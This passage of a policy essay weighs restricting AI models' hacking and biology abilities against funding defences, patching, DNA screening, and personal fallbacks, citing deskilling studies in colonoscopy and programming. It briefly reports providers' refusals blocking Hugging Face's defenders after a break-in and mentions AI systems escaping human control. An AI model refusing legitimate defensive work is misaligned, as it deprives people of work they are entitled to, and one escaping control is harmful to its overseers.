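Deployment speed is the easiest to measure, because patches have dates, but current figures lead to very different estimates. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of about 63 days for organisations to fix known flaws. Together these imply a μ of about 4.7. But the two-week average can't include unpatched flaws, and by November maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. If those reports were three months old on average, μ would be about 0.5. With attackers at the baseline rate, a one-year head start would succeed 83% of the time if μ is 4.7 and 26% of the time if it is 0.5.

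Better records would settle much of this. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had made public only 7,349 of its 37,966 findings by November. For each confirmed flaw, the company could publish how long it took for a maintainer to learn of it, for a patch to come out and for the patch to reach most users, without describing flaws that are still dangerous.

The nearest measurement of attackers' substitution is AISI's gap of four to seven months between closed models and open ones with similar hacking skill. If attackers needed that long on average, λ would be between about 1.7 and 3, and the baseline chance of a successful one-year head start would fall from 0.70 to between 0.45 and 0.58. But a particular group may need more or less time than the gap between release dates. A state could steal the model sooner, and a small hospital might never run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and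 for which Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors. Commey suggests recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights and the day each group could use it. The weights came 264 days after the announcement for the largest version of GPT-2 and 11 days after it for Kimi K3.

Providers could also measure how often they block defenders and how long it takes to get a block lifted. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to analyse, and refusals made them switch to GLM-5.2. But their account doesn't include a refusal rate or the amount of time the company lost. A provider could safely measure refusals and delays by replaying old incidents and timing its own approval process.

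Opportunistic misuse is much harder to count, because criminals rarely reveal which model they used or whether they would have managed without it. Investigators could compare attacks by unskilled groups before and after a major open release, but better models, new software flaws and changes in policing would also affect the numbers. The loss from a catastrophe that has never happened can't be estimated from records, so reviewers can only state the figure they are assuming and calculate how high it would have to be to change their decision.

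## Building defences and personal fallbacks instead of limiting access

Restrictions on AI models become less effective as substitutes spread, and they burden legitimate users from the first day. Some researchers therefore want governments and companies to focus less on restricting access and more on limiting the damage from misuse. A hospital that can quickly restore its records from a backup has less to fear from ransomware, whichever model the attacker used. People who rely on AI can similarly prepare for losing access to it.

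### Four arguments for resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps. A developer creates a capability, people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two steps and adaptation on the other three. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and plant false documents so that a thief can't trust what he steals.

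Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside restrictions, which they expect to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks readers to imagine a bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks dangerous AI abilities spread in a similar way, since a task that once required a world-class computing centre can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. She calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes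 widely available an "adaptation buffer", and says governments and companies should use it to prepare infrastructure operators, develop vaccines and plan for recovery. They can lengthen it by delaying wide release or by forecasting the ability sooner.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that relying on keeping AI in few hands creates a single point of failure, because one leak of a model's weights can defeat the whole policy. When many products use the same few models, one flaw also exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s.

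In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor added a political objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 did all three. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such measures with US export controls on encryption software. Officials feared the software would help criminals, but court rulings and later executive decisions loosened the controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

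On 29 June, two days before Fable 5 returned, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, applied similar arguments to Mythos. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and use up money and attention that could go into patching. It also predicts that an open model with the same risky abilities will be available within a year. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits that August.

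### Whether a delay helps

None of these writers rejects every temporary limit. Toner favours limited delays and sees value in open models arriving months or years after closed ones. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but calls the current approach excessive. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that, with limited exceptions, such restrictions make AI risks worse in the long run. By 2026 they accepted that limits might help in the short run and that well-run testing before release could give defenders time, but expected a gain of a few months at most.

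The main disagreement is about whether limits support defensive work or draw resources away from it. Toner wants a delay to give defenders time to work, while the Stimson Center fears that restriction will take the money and attention defenders need. The executive order of 2 June combined early government access to models with a clearinghouse for software repairs, so a government can attempt both limits and defensive work. But the Stimson Center reports that the same administration proposed cutting $700 million for 2027 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American civilian networks, though Congress decides the final budget. Restricting Fable 5 cost the government very little, so it can't explain a cut of that size.

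Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more convincing reason why governments neglect defence. A cabinet secretary can restrict a company with one letter, whereas resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to change how they work. Officials may therefore restrict access even where defence would do more good. Delaying access is much less useful if nobody builds defences in the meantime, so whoever imposes a delay should be able to name the defensive work it allows.

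### Defences and their funding

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls current efforts to build resilience against AI "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content are still at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harm from AI.

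**Faster patching** is the defence with the longest record. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software companies responded to internet worms with bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), automated testing and better updates, without restricting access to computers. AI can also help. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding TRACTOR, a project to translate old programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Translating them could remove whole classes of flaws before anyone has to report them.

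OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to defenders of essential services may speed up repairs, but nobody can patch a flaw that only attackers know about. Hospitals and utilities therefore also need measures such as separating their networks and keeping backups offline.

**Funding for volunteer maintainers** would help with the slowest part of patching. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source bodies would pay 20 engineers for a year at $200,000 each. By November, maintainers had yet to patch about 4,460 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so each engineer would have to fix about one every working day to clear them in that year. Companies that scanned their own code with Anthropic's tool repaired it much faster, which suggests paid staff make a large difference. Funders could test this by comparing how quickly similar projects release fixes with and without a grant.

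**Screening of DNA orders** is meant to stop an attacker who already has a dangerous design. The supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. Privately funded buyers are not covered and can choose a less careful supplier. Screening works whether the attacker's design came from an AI model or a textbook, but it may miss a new design that doesn't resemble anything on the supplier's list.

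Disease surveillance limits the damage if an attack succeeds. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak nine days earlier means finding it with an eighth as many cases. Health workers then need protective equipment, treatments and a way to reach patients. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this kind of dependence with Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

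AI companies and governments have committed little to resilience compared with what investors spend on AI. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, another $50 million from OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic for economic research and policy ideas, and up to £4 million in British government grants. These total about $67 million, or 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. None of this money is specifically for DNA screening or disease surveillance. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but to a range of causes, only some of which concern AI resilience. Ordinary health and security budgets also pay for some defences, so the $67 million understates total spending.

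Organisations underinvest in defences partly because the benefits are spread widely. A water company that secures its network also protects local hospitals and businesses, but it pays the whole cost. Governments can encourage more investment with tax credits, liability rules or a promise to buy a product, such as a vaccine, if someone develops it.

### Attacks that need to succeed only once

Resilience works best against harms that are frequent and repairable. If defences stop 90% of attempted frauds, the rest still hurt their victims, but total losses fall by about 90% and banks can learn from each failure. But if 20 groups independently try to start a pandemic, and defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Even if defences were 99% reliable, it would be about 18%.

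Restrictions can help by reducing the number of attempts. With defences that stop 99% of attempts, keeping half the groups from trying would cut the chance of a pandemic from 18% to about 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why better defences don't make restrictions redundant when a single success is catastrophic.

Some defences also take longer to build than a restriction is likely to last. A company can patch a browser in the few months before open models catch up, but a country can't replace the control systems in its power stations in that time. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after they understood its dangers, and warn that some harm from AI may be irreversible. Toner admits that the adaptation buffer may be too short, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

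Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can stop biological attacks without restricting AI, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The laboratory study of beginners supports their argument, at least for attackers without laboratory experience. But Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

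But restrictions also fail once a substitute spreads, which can happen before an equally capable model is released. Goemans and colleagues point out that users can improve a weaker model by giving it more computing time or better software tools. With one new technique, a small open Qwen model performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Limiting AI help with designing pathogens may be worthwhile while it works, but governments also need defences that will still work afterwards. Long restrictions on help with most hacking are harder to justify, because defenders can repair the damage and need the same tools.

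### What people can do without AI

Losing access to AI does more damage if people can no longer do the work themselves. Researchers have looked for this loss of skill in doctors who perform colonoscopies, which examine the bowel for early signs of cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

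Rogelberg (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. But the patients examined before and after the change differed, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which can affect how many they find.

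A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
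|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors gained practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Doctors may well lose skill through using AI, but there is little evidence of it so far.

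There is better evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar library with or without an AI assistant. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, had 35 minutes for the coding tasks and then took a 25-minute quiz without AI, according to InfoQ (2026) and Anthropic, where the researchers worked. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest for debugging, a skill programmers need to check an AI's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference. The quiz came right after one short session, so the study can't show how the groups would compare after months of work.

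Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to testing a sudden cut-off. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which the researchers then removed without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost AI solved 71%, against 77% for those who never had it. The first experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers excluded weak participants in a way that may have exaggerated it. People who had lost AI also skipped more problems in both experiments, though the difference in the second could be due to chance.

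How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their pay also didn't depend on correct answers, and someone whose job was at stake might have tried harder.

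These results complicate the case for giving defenders wide access to AI. A hospital that can no longer investigate a break-in without its AI tool has become more dependent on the provider, even if the tool catches more attacks while it works.

### Choosing a fallback

People can prepare for a cut-off in several ways, each of which covers different problems:

| Fallback | When it helps | When it fails |
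|---|---|---|
| Second provider | One company has an outage, closes an account or retires a model | The same government order or similar filters affect both companies |
| Exported data | The user has to move work to another model | The new model handles the same instructions differently |
| Local model | Hosted models are unavailable or block legitimate work | The work requires a better model or more hardware than the user has |
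| Practised skills | No suitable model is available, or someone must check an AI's work | The task is too large or specialised to do by hand |

A second provider is the easiest fallback for most people. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its users could turn to GPT-5.5 the same evening. But two weeks later, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so a second American provider offers limited protection against American policy. A foreign company could reduce this risk by also using a provider in another country or an open model. A second provider may also not help a biologist, since OpenAI and Anthropic may block the same question.

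Exported data makes switching quicker. Users can keep important documents, instructions and conversations in ordinary files instead of leaving them in a provider's system. This would have preserved what GPT-4o's users had written with the model, though not the model's way of responding. A business can also save 20 or so typical tasks with good answers and use them to test a replacement before relying on it.

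Users should download and try a local model while they still have access to their usual one, because the local model may be able to summarise a report but not repair their software.

Practising skills without AI takes time and can have other drawbacks. The Decoder reported that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for regular practice without AI. But Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If those figures held everywhere, a doctor who worked without AI in one examination out of ten would lower their overall detection rate by about 0.8 percentage points. Doctors could avoid this reduction by practising on recorded examinations. Programmers can practise with fewer drawbacks by trying to find a bug themselves before they ask an AI, and then asking for a hint instead of the corrected code.

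How much preparation is worthwhile depends on how much harm a day without AI would do. Someone who uses it to plan meals needs no fallback. A clinic that relies on it to schedule patients or interpret scans should switch it off for some low-risk work on a quiet day to find out which tasks staff can no longer do without it.
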